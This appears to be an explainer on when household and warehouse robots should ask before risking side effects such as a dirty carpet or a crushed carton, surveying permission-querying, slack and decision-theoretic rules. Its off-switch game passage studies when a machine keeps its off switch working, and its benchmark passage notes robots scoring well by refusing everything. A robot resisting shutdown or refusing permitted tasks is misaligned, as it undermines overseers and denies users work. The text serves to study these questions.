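# When a household or warehouse robot should stop and ask about a possible side effect

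## The choice between acting, asking and abstaining

Household and warehouse robots sometimes damage things unrelated to their task. Researchers call this damage a side effect. A robot that detects a possible side effect can act anyway, ask a person, or abstain. Engineers have proposed several rules for making that choice, but the rules conflict even in ordinary situations.

Suppose someone sends a home robot to switch off a heater. The shorter route crosses a pale carpet, and the robot's wheels may be dirty from the hall. The longer route runs over bare floor. Nobody has told the robot anything about the carpet. Or suppose a warehouse supervisor tells a robot to lift a carton, and the robot's camera picks up a dark patch along the bottom edge that looks like damp. Damp cardboard is weak, so the gripper might crush the side and drop the contents, or it might lift the carton without trouble.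 Both instructions are clear, but neither mentions the possible damage.

### What counts as a side effect

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. They attribute such effects to robots affecting parts of their surroundings that their model (the robot's internal description of how the world works) and objective don't cover. They exclude breakdowns and deliberate attacks, so crushing a carton while lifting it exactly as planned is a side effect, but dropping it because a motor fails is not.

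In robot planning, a feature is one aspect of the state of the world, such as whether the carpet is clean. A reward is a number the designer assigns to outcomes so that the robot can rank them. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the robot takes in each state. If the reward depends only on whether the robot reaches the heater and how long it takes, the robot crosses the carpet every time under the best policy, because the carpet's cleanliness does not affect the reward.

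In a stock example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, where the quickest route involves knocking over a vase of water. If the reward has no term for the vase, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for that, but nobody can list everything else the robot should avoid damaging, such as electrical sockets and walls. The paper's broader point is that an objective that omits something gives it no value, so the robot may cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues also expect unplanned disruptions to be harmful on average, since the current state of things may already reflect what people want. This is a reason for some caution even when the robot cannot identify a specific harm.

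Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository of cases from deployed systems, lists similar real incidents. In American homes in 2016 and 2019, Roomba vacuum cleaners ran over dog faeces and kept going, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea in February 2015, a vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and the fire department had to free her. The repository also records whether each machine finished its job. The Roombas did, so they succeeded if judged only by completing the cleaning cycle. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the hair problem emerged only once the machines were in use in Asia, which suggests that testing in one setting can reveal little about another.

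### The properties that bear on the choice

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties. Five of them matter to a robot deciding whether to cross a carpet. The other two, how often the effect occurs and whether it blocks the task, matter mostly to designers.

Side effects range from ones people can ignore to ones that endanger them. The survey speculates that many fall in between, serious enough to need attention but not to take the product out of service. The carpet and the carton both belong in this middle range, where asking looks most useful. Few people want a robot to consult them about a scuffed skirting board, and a robot about to injure someone should stop without waiting for permission.

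Whether a side effect is reversible depends partly on who can repair it. A broken vase stays broken, but marks on a wall can be painted over, though the robot may need someone else to do it. In practice, an effect is irreversible when nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost, so reversibility depends on what the owner can afford as well as on physics. Dust comes out of a pale carpet, for example, but oil may not.

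What the robot needs to ask depends on whether it can avoid the side effect. The home robot can often spare the carpet by taking the longer route, without asking anyone. If the warehouse robot has only its gripper, it cannot lift the carton without taking the risk. Some harms cannot be avoided while doing the task. *Social Impact*, part of an online textbook at artint.info, describes a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but may be unable to avoid running over ants outdoors. In such cases, somebody has to weigh the task against the thing at risk. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this requires feedback from the user, because people differ in what they will tolerate.

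Observability covers both noticing a side effect and knowing whether anyone minds it, which are easy to confuse. A robot may see the scratch it has just made on a wall and have no idea that anyone minds. Better cameras only help it see the scratch. To judge whether anyone minds, it needs general knowledge about what people value, or information from a person.

Finally, an effect may be certain or only probable. Muddy wheels will always mark a pale carpet, but a damp carton may hold when the robot lifts it. The survey gives the example of a robot that sometimes slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in a fifth of those slips. Probable harms are awkward to ask about because the person answering has to judge a risk, often with less information about the carton, for example, than the robot's sensors have already collected.

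### Act, ask, abstain, or look again

A robot acts when it carries on with the planned action without consulting anyone. It asks when it puts a question to a person and uses the answer to decide whether to go on, so announcing that it is crossing the carpet without waiting for a reply does not count as asking. It abstains when it leaves the action undone, whether by stopping, taking another route or giving up the task. The home robot that goes the long way round therefore abstains from crossing the carpet, even though it still reaches the heater.

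Definitions of abstaining vary. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, count a request for clarification as a form of abstaining. It is better to keep the two apart because they have different drawbacks. A question takes a person's time and attention, while a robot that quietly gives up takes neither but leaves the task undone, such as turning off a heater.

Before choosing to act, ask or abstain, the robot can look again. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, separate information that is missing from the robot's view from information that only the person has. The robot can get the first kind by moving its camera, but it has to ask for the second. They tested this with a camera mounted on a tabletop arm, comparing four methods in each of nine scenes. When the object the user wanted lay outside the first view, the methods that could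 only ask questions never found it, while the arm that moved its camera did. In three other scenes, the question-only methods picked the right object, but only because a person told them something that moving the camera would have shown. When the user wanted one of several medicines that were all in plain sight, looking again could not show which one, so the robot had to ask. Nine scenes is a small sample, but the distinction between the two kinds of information hardly depends on the number of scenes.

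*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord may run through the handle of a glass pitcher. Moving the lamp could drag the pitcher off the table, even if the robot's arm touches only the lamp. The paper argues that if the robot cannot see where the cord runs, it should inspect the scene from another side or ask the user before it moves the lamp. A robot that doesn't check may present a guess as fact. In an example from *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a robot whether the bathroom floor is wet, and the robot answers "dry" without ever having been in the bathroom.

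A closer look at the carpet may settle the question by revealing a plastic runner, but if it reveals bare pale wool, the robot still won't know whether the owner minds. Some checks also require touch, which can cause damage. The warehouse robot could press the side of the carton to test its stiffness and might cave it in. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) states more generally that a robot must balance what a physical probe would reveal against the risk of irreversible disruption, and that it needs a rule for when to stop gathering information.

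Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, say the choice depends on how much time and effort another look would take, how likely it is to settle the doubt, how reversible the action is, and what happens if the robot gets it wrong. A slight doubt may be acceptable when the robot can undo the action but unacceptable when it can't. They leave the choice as an open problem.

### "May I cross the carpet?" and "Which cup?"

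Most research on robots that ask questions concerns unclear instructions. Someone says "bring me the cup", there are three cups on the table, and the robot asks which. Liu and Yang's history is almost entirely about this problem, from early systems that asked a person to choose between matching objects to later ones that estimate when an instruction is too ambiguous to carry out alone. Yeke and colleagues test robot planners on eight kinds of faulty instruction. Some refer to an object that isn't there, some describe an impossible action ("put the keyboard inside the cup"), and some don't specify which of several blocks is meant. The best model they tested abstained on 39.0% of 6,069 such instructions. That is a poor result, but it is little evidence of how robots handle the side effects of a clear instruction, such as damage to a carpet.

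With the cups, the robot can detect the ambiguity by comparing the instruction with the scene and finding three matches. A side effect is harder to detect this way, because nothing in "switch off the heater" refers to the carpet. The person who gave the order may not have thought of the carpet either, so the robot has to raise the subject. A method that performs well on cups may therefore fail to detect the risk to the carpet at all. The answer "yes, you may cross" also does more than complete the instruction, as "the blue one" does. It gives a permission, and the robot then has to work out whether that permission still holds tomorrow, or with muddier wheels.

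There is less work on questions like the carpet one. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have a simulated robot query people to learn a penalty for side effects. The robot chooses which situations to ask about and what form the question takes, accounting for the burden each form places on the person. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction does harm. In 34 of them the instruction sounds ordinary, such as an instruction to close a microwave when a cat is sitting in the path of the door. The hazards include property damage, but the simulator cannot show dirt on a surface, so the benchmark does not cover the carpet case. The agents can refuse a task but cannot ask about it, and because none of the harmful tasks can be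 finished safely, they cannot take a longer, safer route.

### Needless and missed questions

A robot that can ask questions can make two kinds of mistake. It asks a needless question when the answer would not have changed what it should do. For example, if the owner says "of course, go across", the robot could have crossed without asking. It misses a question when it acts without asking and does harm, and would have been told "no" had it asked.

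A robot that asks fewer needless questions tends to cause more damage, and vice versa, because it works from an imperfect signal. A warehouse robot might have 1,000 cartons to move, 20 of them too weak to lift, and a camera program that scores each one for damp. It asks its supervisor whenever the score passes a threshold. A low threshold might catch 18 of the weak cartons but also flag 98 of the 980 sound ones. The supervisor then answers 116 questions, 98 of them needless, and the robot crushes two cartons. A high threshold might catch 10 weak cartons and flag about 10 sound ones, which means about 10 needless questions and 10 crushed cartons. These figures are invented, but whenever harm is rare, even a fairly good detector produces more false alarms than true ones once it is sensitive enough to catch nearly everything. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error, but a better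 signal can, and this is the main reason for the robot to look again.

Which exchange is best depends on what the errors cost, and a single score can hide that. *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people through a series of steps, proposes a measure called clarification utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Accuracy here is the share of steps on which the robot gave the right help. A robot that never asks and is right nine times in ten scores 0.90. A robot that asks once every five steps and is always right scores 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so it ranks lower. That ranking may be sensible if a mistake means fetching the wrong cup, but it is a bad one if every tenth step ruins a carton of glassware, because the formula weights all mistakes equally and penalizes all questions equally.

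Tests that measure only one of the errors can mislead more badly. Every instruction in the benchmark by Yeke and colleagues calls for abstaining, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. Adding an explicit policy on abstaining to the prompt raised one robotics model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% on a sample of 1,000 tasks, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many reasonable requests the more cautious model would now refuse or delay. To guard against this, Chang and colleagues include 12 harmless scenes, such as closing a microwave with nothing in the way, where a refusal counts as an error. Twelve is few beside 91, but these scenes do expose a robot that scores well on safety by doing nothing.

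### Four rules and four disputed facts

The proposed rules strike this balance differently. Under the rule *ask before changing anything not explicitly permitted*, the robot avoids changing any feature that nobody has cleared, and asks only if it cannot finish the task otherwise. Under *ask when the answer is worth more than the question costs*, it weighs the harm an answer might prevent against the time and annoyance of the question. Under *ask when the situation is too uncertain or unfamiliar for a guarantee*, it asks a person whenever it cannot keep its chance of error within a set limit. Under *act under supervision and learn from interruptions*, it acts while a person watches, and learns each time that person stops it, corrects it or takes over.

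Much of the disagreement between the rules depends on facts about people and machines. One is how many questions people will accept before they ignore the robot or switch it off. Another is whether a robot can recognize a possible harm that its model leaves out, since it cannot ask about a carpet unless it has some reason to think the carpet could be damaged. It is also unclear how reliable the answers will be, since the person may be distracted or may not have seen the carton. Stopping to ask also works only if the robot can stop safely, even with a carton already in the air, and someone is there to answer.

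## Ask before changing anything not explicitly permitted

People who give a robot a task leave out most of what they care about. They forget some of it, lack the patience to list the rest, and assume the robot has common sense, such as knowing that a cat will escape through an open door. If nobody has mentioned the carpet, the robot cannot infer that it has permission to dirty the carpet. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) therefore concludes that the robot should leave a thing alone until a person explicitly permits the change.

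Under this rule the robot needs only a record of what people have permitted. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the owner is to mind a side effect or what a stained carpet would cost, either of which it could get badly wrong. It never fails to ask when it should about the things on its list, because it never changes one of them without permission. It can still ask needless questions, and Zhang and colleagues put most of their work into reducing these. They rule out asking about everything, which they call "unbearably tedious" for the user.

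### A room with a carpet, boxes and doors

Their example is close to the errand with the heater. A person asks a robot to turn off a switch in the far corner of a building as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Three slower routes go through an open door, d1, into a room where two boxes, b1 and b2, stand in the way. The robot can push b1 aside, which is the quickest of the three, push b2 aside, or walk around all the boxes, which is the slowest. All three routes also require it to open a second door, d2. The boxes may hold something fragile, and the user knows what is in them but the robot doesn't. A third box, b3, and a third door, d3, are elsewhere.

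The robot sorts the features of this scene into three groups. It may change the free features, such as its own position and the switch, because the task implies as much. It must not change the locked ones. Nobody has told it whether it may change the unknown ones, here the carpet, the boxes and the doors. Zhang and colleagues have the robot treat an unknown feature as locked until a person frees it. They also assume that the robot's existing free and locked labels match the user's wishes, so the rule does not protect the carpet if someone has wrongly marked it as free.

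The robot then looks for what Zhang and colleagues call a safely optimal policy, the best plan that never changes a locked or unknown feature. It can find one by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a total under constraints. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the plan takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The robot maximizes

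Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to

x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

A further constraint keeps the visits to states consistent with how the robot's actions lead from one state to the next. The ban on unpermitted changes holds regardless of reward, so the robot will not cross the carpet however much time that would save. The ban also applies throughout the plan, so a robot that opens d2 and shuts it again has still broken it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a looser category for such cases, a revertible feature, which the robot may change as long as it restores the feature by the end.

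### Which features are worth asking about

The robot finds out which questions could matter by planning for imagined answers. If every unknown feature is free, the best plan crosses the carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to its list of relevant features. If the carpet is locked, the best plan moves b1 and opens d2, so the robot adds both to the list. If the carpet and b1 are locked, the robot would move b2 and open d2. If the carpet and both boxes are locked, it would walk around the boxes and open d2. If the carpet and d2 are locked, it cannot reach the switch.

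The robot doesn't need to ask about box b3 or door d3, because the best plan leaves them alone whatever the person says about the other features. Permission to move b3, for example, could not change what the robot does. Zhang and colleagues prove that the search finds every plan that could be best under some set of answers. Four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot skips 11 of them, because locking a feature that the best plan doesn't touch leaves that plan the best.

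This screening removes questions that are needless whatever the answer. A robot that asks about one feature at a time can avoid more questions by ordering them sensibly. It has no reason to ask about b1 or b2 until it knows it may open d2, since both routes go through that door.

### Choosing a single question

The 2018 paper is mainly about a robot that already has a safe, though perhaps slow, plan and may ask the user one question about k features. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, where k = 2, the robot asks whether it may move each of two boxes, and the person allows it to move Box 1 but not Box 2. The robot must choose which features to ask about without knowing how likely each answer is.

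It does so by minimax regret, a rule for choosing the option whose worst case is least bad compared with the alternatives. Let q be the set of features in the question, and c the set that the person would in fact permit the robot to change. Write u(q, c) for the value of the best plan after the answer, when the robot may change an unknown feature only if it is in both q and c. The worst-case regret of a question is

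MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

where q′ is any question about k relevant features. The robot asks the question with the smallest MR(q).

For each question it could ask, the robot calculates the most that a different question could have improved the result, across all the wishes the person might have. It then asks the question for which that amount is smallest.

As an example with invented travel times, suppose the building also has a long route over bare floor that takes 30 seconds and changes nothing. Crossing the carpet takes 10 seconds, going past b1 takes 14, going past b2 takes 16, and walking around the boxes takes 20. The robot may ask about two features.

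If the robot asks about the two boxes, the adversary frees the carpet and locks everything else. The robot then has to take the 30-second route, but it could have arrived in 10 seconds if its question had included the carpet, so its regret is 20 seconds. Any other question that leaves out the carpet has the same worst case. If the robot asks about the carpet and one box, the adversary locks the carpet and frees b1 and d2. The robot still has no permission to open d2 and takes 30 seconds. Asking about b1 and d2 would have cut that to 14, so the regret is 16. If the robot asks about the carpet and d2, it can walk around the boxes in 20 seconds under the same wishes, and the regret is only 6. It therefore asks about the carpet and d2.

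The robot only has to check the plans from its earlier search that change at most k unknown features, not every combination of wishes and rival questions. This is enough because the adversary gains nothing by freeing a feature that the rival question leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets and a switch in the opposite corner. The robot lost up to one point for each bare square it crossed and nothing for carpeted squares, so it usually preferred to walk on carpet, but it could always take a bare route along the edge. Over 1,500 trials, the method always found a question with the smallest worst-case regret, as their proof guarantees, and it was much faster than checking every possible question. A greedy shortcut, which builds up the question from the features an adversary would exploit, was faster still and often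 good enough for short questions. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features, while the choice of method made little difference when the robot could ask about nearly all of them. The slides include a small case with three carpets where asking about one pair of features gives a worst-case regret of 10 and asking about another pair gives 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users. Their main comparison scores each method by worst-case regret, which their method minimizes, so no rival could have beaten it. They also ran a fairer test, in which each feature had some probability of being free to change and the score was the average regret. Their method still beat the greedy shortcut at intermediate probabilities. Questions rarely helped when the user was very likely to refuse, and the shortcut did equally well when the user was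 very likely to agree.

### When no safe plan is known

In Zhang and colleagues' version of the room, the robot has no route it already knows to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. Because a robot could avoid side effects by standing still, the paper also requires it to reach its goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it knows whether a safe plan exists. If the answers permit every change that at least one plan would make, the robot carries out the best permitted plan. If they forbid at least one change in every possible plan, the robot stops and tells the person that it cannot reach the goal safely. In the room, the robot can go ahead once the person lets it cross the carpet, but must stop if the person refuses permission for both the carpet and d2.

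The order in which the robot asks its questions affects how many it needs to ask. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot can reach a switch by two routes. Both change feature 1, the upper route also changes feature 2, and the lower one also changes feature 3. The chance that feature 1 is free to change is 0.5, and for features 2 and 3 it is 0.6 each. An obvious heuristic is to take the plan most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature in it that is most likely to be free, which would be feature 2 or 3.

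It does better to start with feature 1, because a refusal there rules out both routes at once. Half the time the robot gets that refusal and stops after one question. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and if the answer is no, which has a chance of 0.4, it asks about feature 3. The average is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

With the heuristic, the robot always needs at least two. If feature 2 is free, it asks about feature 1 and is done. If feature 2 is locked, it asks about feature 3, and if that one is free it still has to ask about feature 1. The average is

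2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.24 questions.

With many features, the robot cannot work out the best order exactly in a reasonable time. Zhang and colleagues instead score each feature by how much progress either answer would make. A no is useful if it rules out many of the remaining plans. A yes is useful if it removes many of the remaining obstacles, where an obstacle is a smallest set of features that would block every plan if they were all locked. In the example, feature 1 is an obstacle by itself, and features 2 and 3 together form the other. The simpler of their two scores multiplies the chance of a yes by the share of obstacles it removes, and adds the chance of a no times the share of plans it rules out. Feature 1 gets

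0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75

and features 2 and 3 get 0.5 each, so the robot starts with feature 1, which is right.

This score can make the robot ask more questions than necessary when a safe plan is unlikely to exist. If feature 1 has a 0.9 chance of being free and the other two have only a 0.1 chance each, the robot still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. Zhang and colleagues' second score also includes the probability that any safe plan exists, which takes more computing. With this score, the robot starts with feature 2 to try to prove the task impossible, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

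In simulated six-by-six rooms with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, choosing questions by either score kept the average number of questions close to the minimum, and the second score came closer. With 14 carpets, finding the best question took about 41 seconds each time, and computing either score was far quicker. Some simpler heuristics did well, but only under particular conditions, such as when most carpets were free. On a larger grid with 40 carpets, the robot had five seconds to list plans and obstacles, then worked from what it had found. The second score still came closest to a benchmark given all the answers in advance.

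Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot knows how likely each feature is to be free, but a robot new to a house would not know this. The probabilities affect only the order of its questions, so a robot with poor estimates asks more questions than it needs to but still changes nothing without permission.

### What the robot has to know beforehand

Someone has to give the robot its list of features, in terms that the person answering its questions also understands. The rule protects only the features on that list. If the list includes the carpet's cleanliness but not the varnish on the floor, the robot can scratch the varnish without breaking the rule.

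Zhang and colleagues also assume that permissions are independent, so the robot learns nothing about one carpet from an answer about another. After being forbidden to cross four white rugs, it would still ask about a fifth, which would annoy the person answering. They suggest that if the robot knows all the boxes have the same status, it can ask about one and apply the answer to the rest, but someone has to supply that knowledge. Permissions can also depend on each other, as in their example where inside doors may stay open as long as outside doors stay shut. The 2020 paper also assumes that nothing in the room changes unless the robot changes it, which is unlikely in a house with people and pets.

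Zhang and colleagues' rule locks every unknown feature equally strictly, whether it concerns a vase or a cushion. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, uses a narrower rule, under which the robot must ask before it throws something away, changes a device setting or touches anything private. Where a mistake would be low-risk and easy to undo, the robot may make one attempt without asking, but must reverse it if the person objects. A robot following this rule could probably open d2 without asking but should not move a box that might hold glass. It would ask fewer questions than under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but it would also have to judge what is reversible. It could get this wrong, for example by opening a door that a cat then goes through.

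Computation is also a problem. In the worst case, the number of plans the robot must work out doubles with each relevant feature, so 10 features mean about a thousand plans and 20 mean about a million. Zhang and colleagues point out that shortcuts in this search don't reduce safety, since they only lead the robot to ask worse questions. But in a large building, even the one plan the robot carries out may be too hard to compute exactly, and they acknowledge that approximate methods may not guarantee safety. This seems the more serious limit, because the guarantee is the main reason to accept such a strict rule.

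### When some harm is unavoidable

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) objects that a robot following this rule gives up when every plan does some harm. In their example, a robot has to push a box across a room, and pushing it over a rug dirties the rug. If the rug covers the whole floor and the owner has not permitted any dirt, Zhang and colleagues' robot stops. Many owners would rather have the box moved with as little dirt as possible. The paper adds that even when the robot can avoid the rug, the owner may prefer some dirt to a job that takes ten times as long.

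If the robot stops, the owner can decide whether to let it change the rug. But the robot cannot tell the owner which of the forbidden plans would do the least damage, because its record shows only what is permitted and what is forbidden. To compare the plans, it needs some measure of how bad each harm is.

Saisubramanian and colleagues supply one in their slack method, which they had introduced in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). Slack is the amount of task performance that the robot may give up to reduce side effects. Write V* for the best value it could achieve on the task, V(π) for the value it achieves under policy π, and δ for the slack. The robot considers only policies for which

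V* − V(π) ≤ δ

and among these it picks one with the lowest expected penalty for side effects. Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, gives a small example in which the cheapest plan costs 10 and the slack is 5. The robot may then use any plan that costs between 10 and 15. In a survey she describes in the same talk, people were generally willing to accept a loss of this kind, such as a longer route.

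To stay within the limit, the robot spreads the slack, δ, over its steps. In each state it keeps only the actions whose long-run task value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best, where γ is its discount factor for future rewards. Saisubramanian and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so the robot can use at most a twentieth of the slack at any one step.

At first the robot doesn't know which actions do harm. It can learn from people who approve or reject its actions, correct it as it works, or show it how to do the job, or it can explore in a simulator that reports penalties. It then trains a model to predict the penalty for actions it has no feedback on, and plans again. If the harm is avoidable, the robot can calculate the smallest slack that avoids it by comparing the best task value with and without the harmful actions. If every plan does some harm, no amount of slack will prevent it, and a person has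 to set the slack.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this on simulated box pushing and on simulated driving, where a car going fast through puddles splashes pedestrians. When the harm was avoidable, avoiding it typically required slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. With 15% slack in box-pushing layouts where every route did some harm, most kinds of feedback reduced the penalties about as well as before. Strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action, did worse because the robot could not tell mild harm from severe harm and so could not choose the milder one. Answers of "free" or "locked" also don't indicate how severe the harm is, so Zhang and colleagues' robot would have the same problem if it tried to carry on.

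The results for unavoidable harm need some caution because they come from one simulated task, and Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that replanning may achieve little in such cases. If the rug runs from wall to wall, the robot has no better route to find. They suggest that the person change the room instead, for example by covering the rug with a protective sheet. In their box-pushing simulation, a simulated helper needed to see at most five of the robot's planned runs to find a change that prevented the side effects without slowing the task.

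Reducing unavoidable harm can also raise the task cost by more than 15%. In the later work by Anand and Saisubramanian, the robot adds the task cost and the learned penalty together with fixed weights and has no slack limit. In one of their simulations, a robot crossing a city had to damage some grass to reach its goal. The robot that learned to limit the damage had an average task cost of 49.2, more than a third higher than the 36.1 for one that ignored the damage, though the first figure varied a good deal. A slack limit would have capped the increase at whatever the owner had agreed to, perhaps with more damage to the grass.

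The 2022 method attaches each penalty to a single action, so it misses harm that only a whole sequence of actions causes. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) extends the approach by learning from entire sequences, and it handles much larger problems. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) extends the use of slack to several robots at once and changes the plans of only some of them, with tests in simulation and on real mobile robots.

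The slack method does not replace the strict rule, because it puts finishing the task ahead of avoiding side effects. If sparing a vase would delay the task by more than the slack allows, the robot breaks the vase. For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to harms that do not threaten anyone's safety. They also admit that the right slack is hard to choose. The robot will use its whole allowance even for a tiny reduction in harm, and an owner may not know in advance how much delay to accept for a cleaner rug. An owner could combine the two approaches by keeping the vase locked, whatever the delay, and allowing slack only for harms such as dirt on the rug.

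## Ask when the answer is worth more than the question costs

An owner who locks a vase forbids every plan that would break it, however useful the plan and however cheap the vase. Some owners would rather have the robot weigh the plan's usefulness against the damage case by case. Under the decision-theoretic rule, the robot assigns values to finishing the task, the possible damage, and the trouble of answering a question. It asks only if it expects the answer to improve its choice enough to outweigh that trouble.

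### The off-switch game

In the simplest case, asking has no downside. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is about to act on a person's behalf but doesn't know what the action is worth to that person. Call this value U, which is positive if the action helps and negative if it does harm. The robot has three options. It can act at once, which yields U. It can announce the action and wait for the person either to allow it, which yields U, or to switch the robot off, which yields 0. Or it can switch itself off, which also yields 0. For a robot facing a damp carton, these options are acting, asking and abstaining.

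Suppose the person is rational, in the narrow sense of allowing the action exactly when U is positive. A robot that waits then gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting does equally well in the first case and worse in the second. Abstaining does equally well in the second case and worse in the first. Waiting is therefore never the worse choice, whatever the robot believes about U. Its advantage over the better of the other two moves is

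Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is the average loss from not acting when the action would have helped, and the second is the average loss from acting when it does harm.

For example, suppose lifting a carton is worth 10 and crushing it is worth −200, so that lifting a weak one comes to −190. If a tenth of damp cartons are weak, acting is worth −10 on average, abstaining 0 and waiting 9. If only one in a hundred is weak, acting is worth 8 and waiting 9.9. The advantage of waiting over the next-best option drops from 9 to 1.9, but it disappears only when the robot is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

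*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working. It concludes that the machine needs some doubt about what people want and some trust in their choices. That trust has limits. In the paper's example, a self-driving car carrying a toddler should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to people who reason imperfectly.

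For a working robot, the bigger gap is that the game has no penalty for waiting. If that were true in a warehouse, a robot should ask about every carton it has the slightest doubt about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes their result by saying that such a robot has a strong incentive to wait for the person but is too inefficient to be useful. But even a robot with the right amount of doubt would ask too often if it assigned no penalty to asking.

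### Horvitz's two thresholds

Horvitz worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz's 1999 paper, lists twelve principles for software that shares control with its user. Among other things, such software should estimate what the user wants, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting on that estimate, and ask when a key point is uncertain. Before asking, it should also consider the drawback of "potentially bothering a user needlessly".

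LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. The expected utility of opening the calendar unasked was

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

where each u is the utility of one outcome. On a graph against p this is a straight line, and so are the matching expressions for doing nothing and for asking. Asking first is usually a little worse than simply doing what the user wants, and a good deal better than doing what the user doesn't want. The line for asking therefore tends to be highest in the middle of the graph. LookOut did nothing when p was below a lower threshold, asked between the two thresholds, and acted above the upper one.

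The thresholds depend on circumstances. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted calendar is more annoying, so the program needs a higher p before it opens one. LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly, without stating any utilities. If a user ignored its question, the program withdrew the offer after a while.

### Thresholds for a possible side effect

The same method works for side effects, except that p is now the probability of harm, so a higher p favours abstaining over acting. Let B be the benefit of doing the task, H the harm if the side effect happens, and c the question cost. Assume for now that the person answers correctly, and that H is greater than B, since otherwise the robot should go ahead whatever the answer.

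- Acting is worth B − pH.
- Abstaining is worth 0.
- Asking is worth (1 − p)B − c, because the robot gets the benefit only if the person says yes, and pays for the question either way.

Asking beats acting when p(H − B) > c, and it beats abstaining when (1 − p)B > c. The robot should therefore ask when

c / (H − B) < p < 1 − c / B

In the damp carton example, B is always 10. H might be 200 for a carton of glassware and 15 for a carton of towels. The question cost might be 2 if the supervisor is standing nearby and 6 if the supervisor has to walk across the warehouse.

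| Harm H | Question cost c | Act | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | p below about 1% | about 1% to 80% | above 80% |
| 15 | 2 | p below 40% | 40% to 80% | above 80% |
| 15 | 6 | p below about 67% | never | above about 67% |

In the last row the two limits cross. Asking would beat acting only if p were above 120%, which is impossible, so the robot acts if p is below B/H and abstains if p is above it. More generally, no question is worth asking if it costs more than B(1 − B/H), which is 9.5 for the glassware and about 3.3 for the towels.

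Raising H lowers the probability of damage at which the robot starts to ask, but doesn't change the probability above which it no longer asks. If the carton is almost certainly too weak, the supervisor will almost certainly say no, however valuable the contents are, and the robot will have asked only to end up abstaining.

Whether the robot should ask depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much a question costs, as well as on how unsure it is. With the towels and the distant supervisor, a robot that is completely undecided, at p = 50%, should lift the carton, because acting is worth 2.5 and asking is worth −1. With the glassware and the nearby supervisor, a robot that is 98% sure the carton will hold should still ask, because asking is worth 7.8 and acting only 6. Methods that weigh only uncertainty against the cost of a question leave out how bad a mistake would be. In *Open-Ended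 Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), for instance, the robot compares the question cost with the entropy of its beliefs about the person's goal, a measure of how evenly they are spread. That may be adequate when all mistakes are about equally bad. *Value of Information* (2026) instead has an agent estimate how much each possible question would improve its expected result, subtract the cost, and ask the best one only if the difference is positive.

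The robot will sometimes ask needless questions, but it can skip any question whose answer could not be useful. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no value as information if its answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions.

### Answers that last

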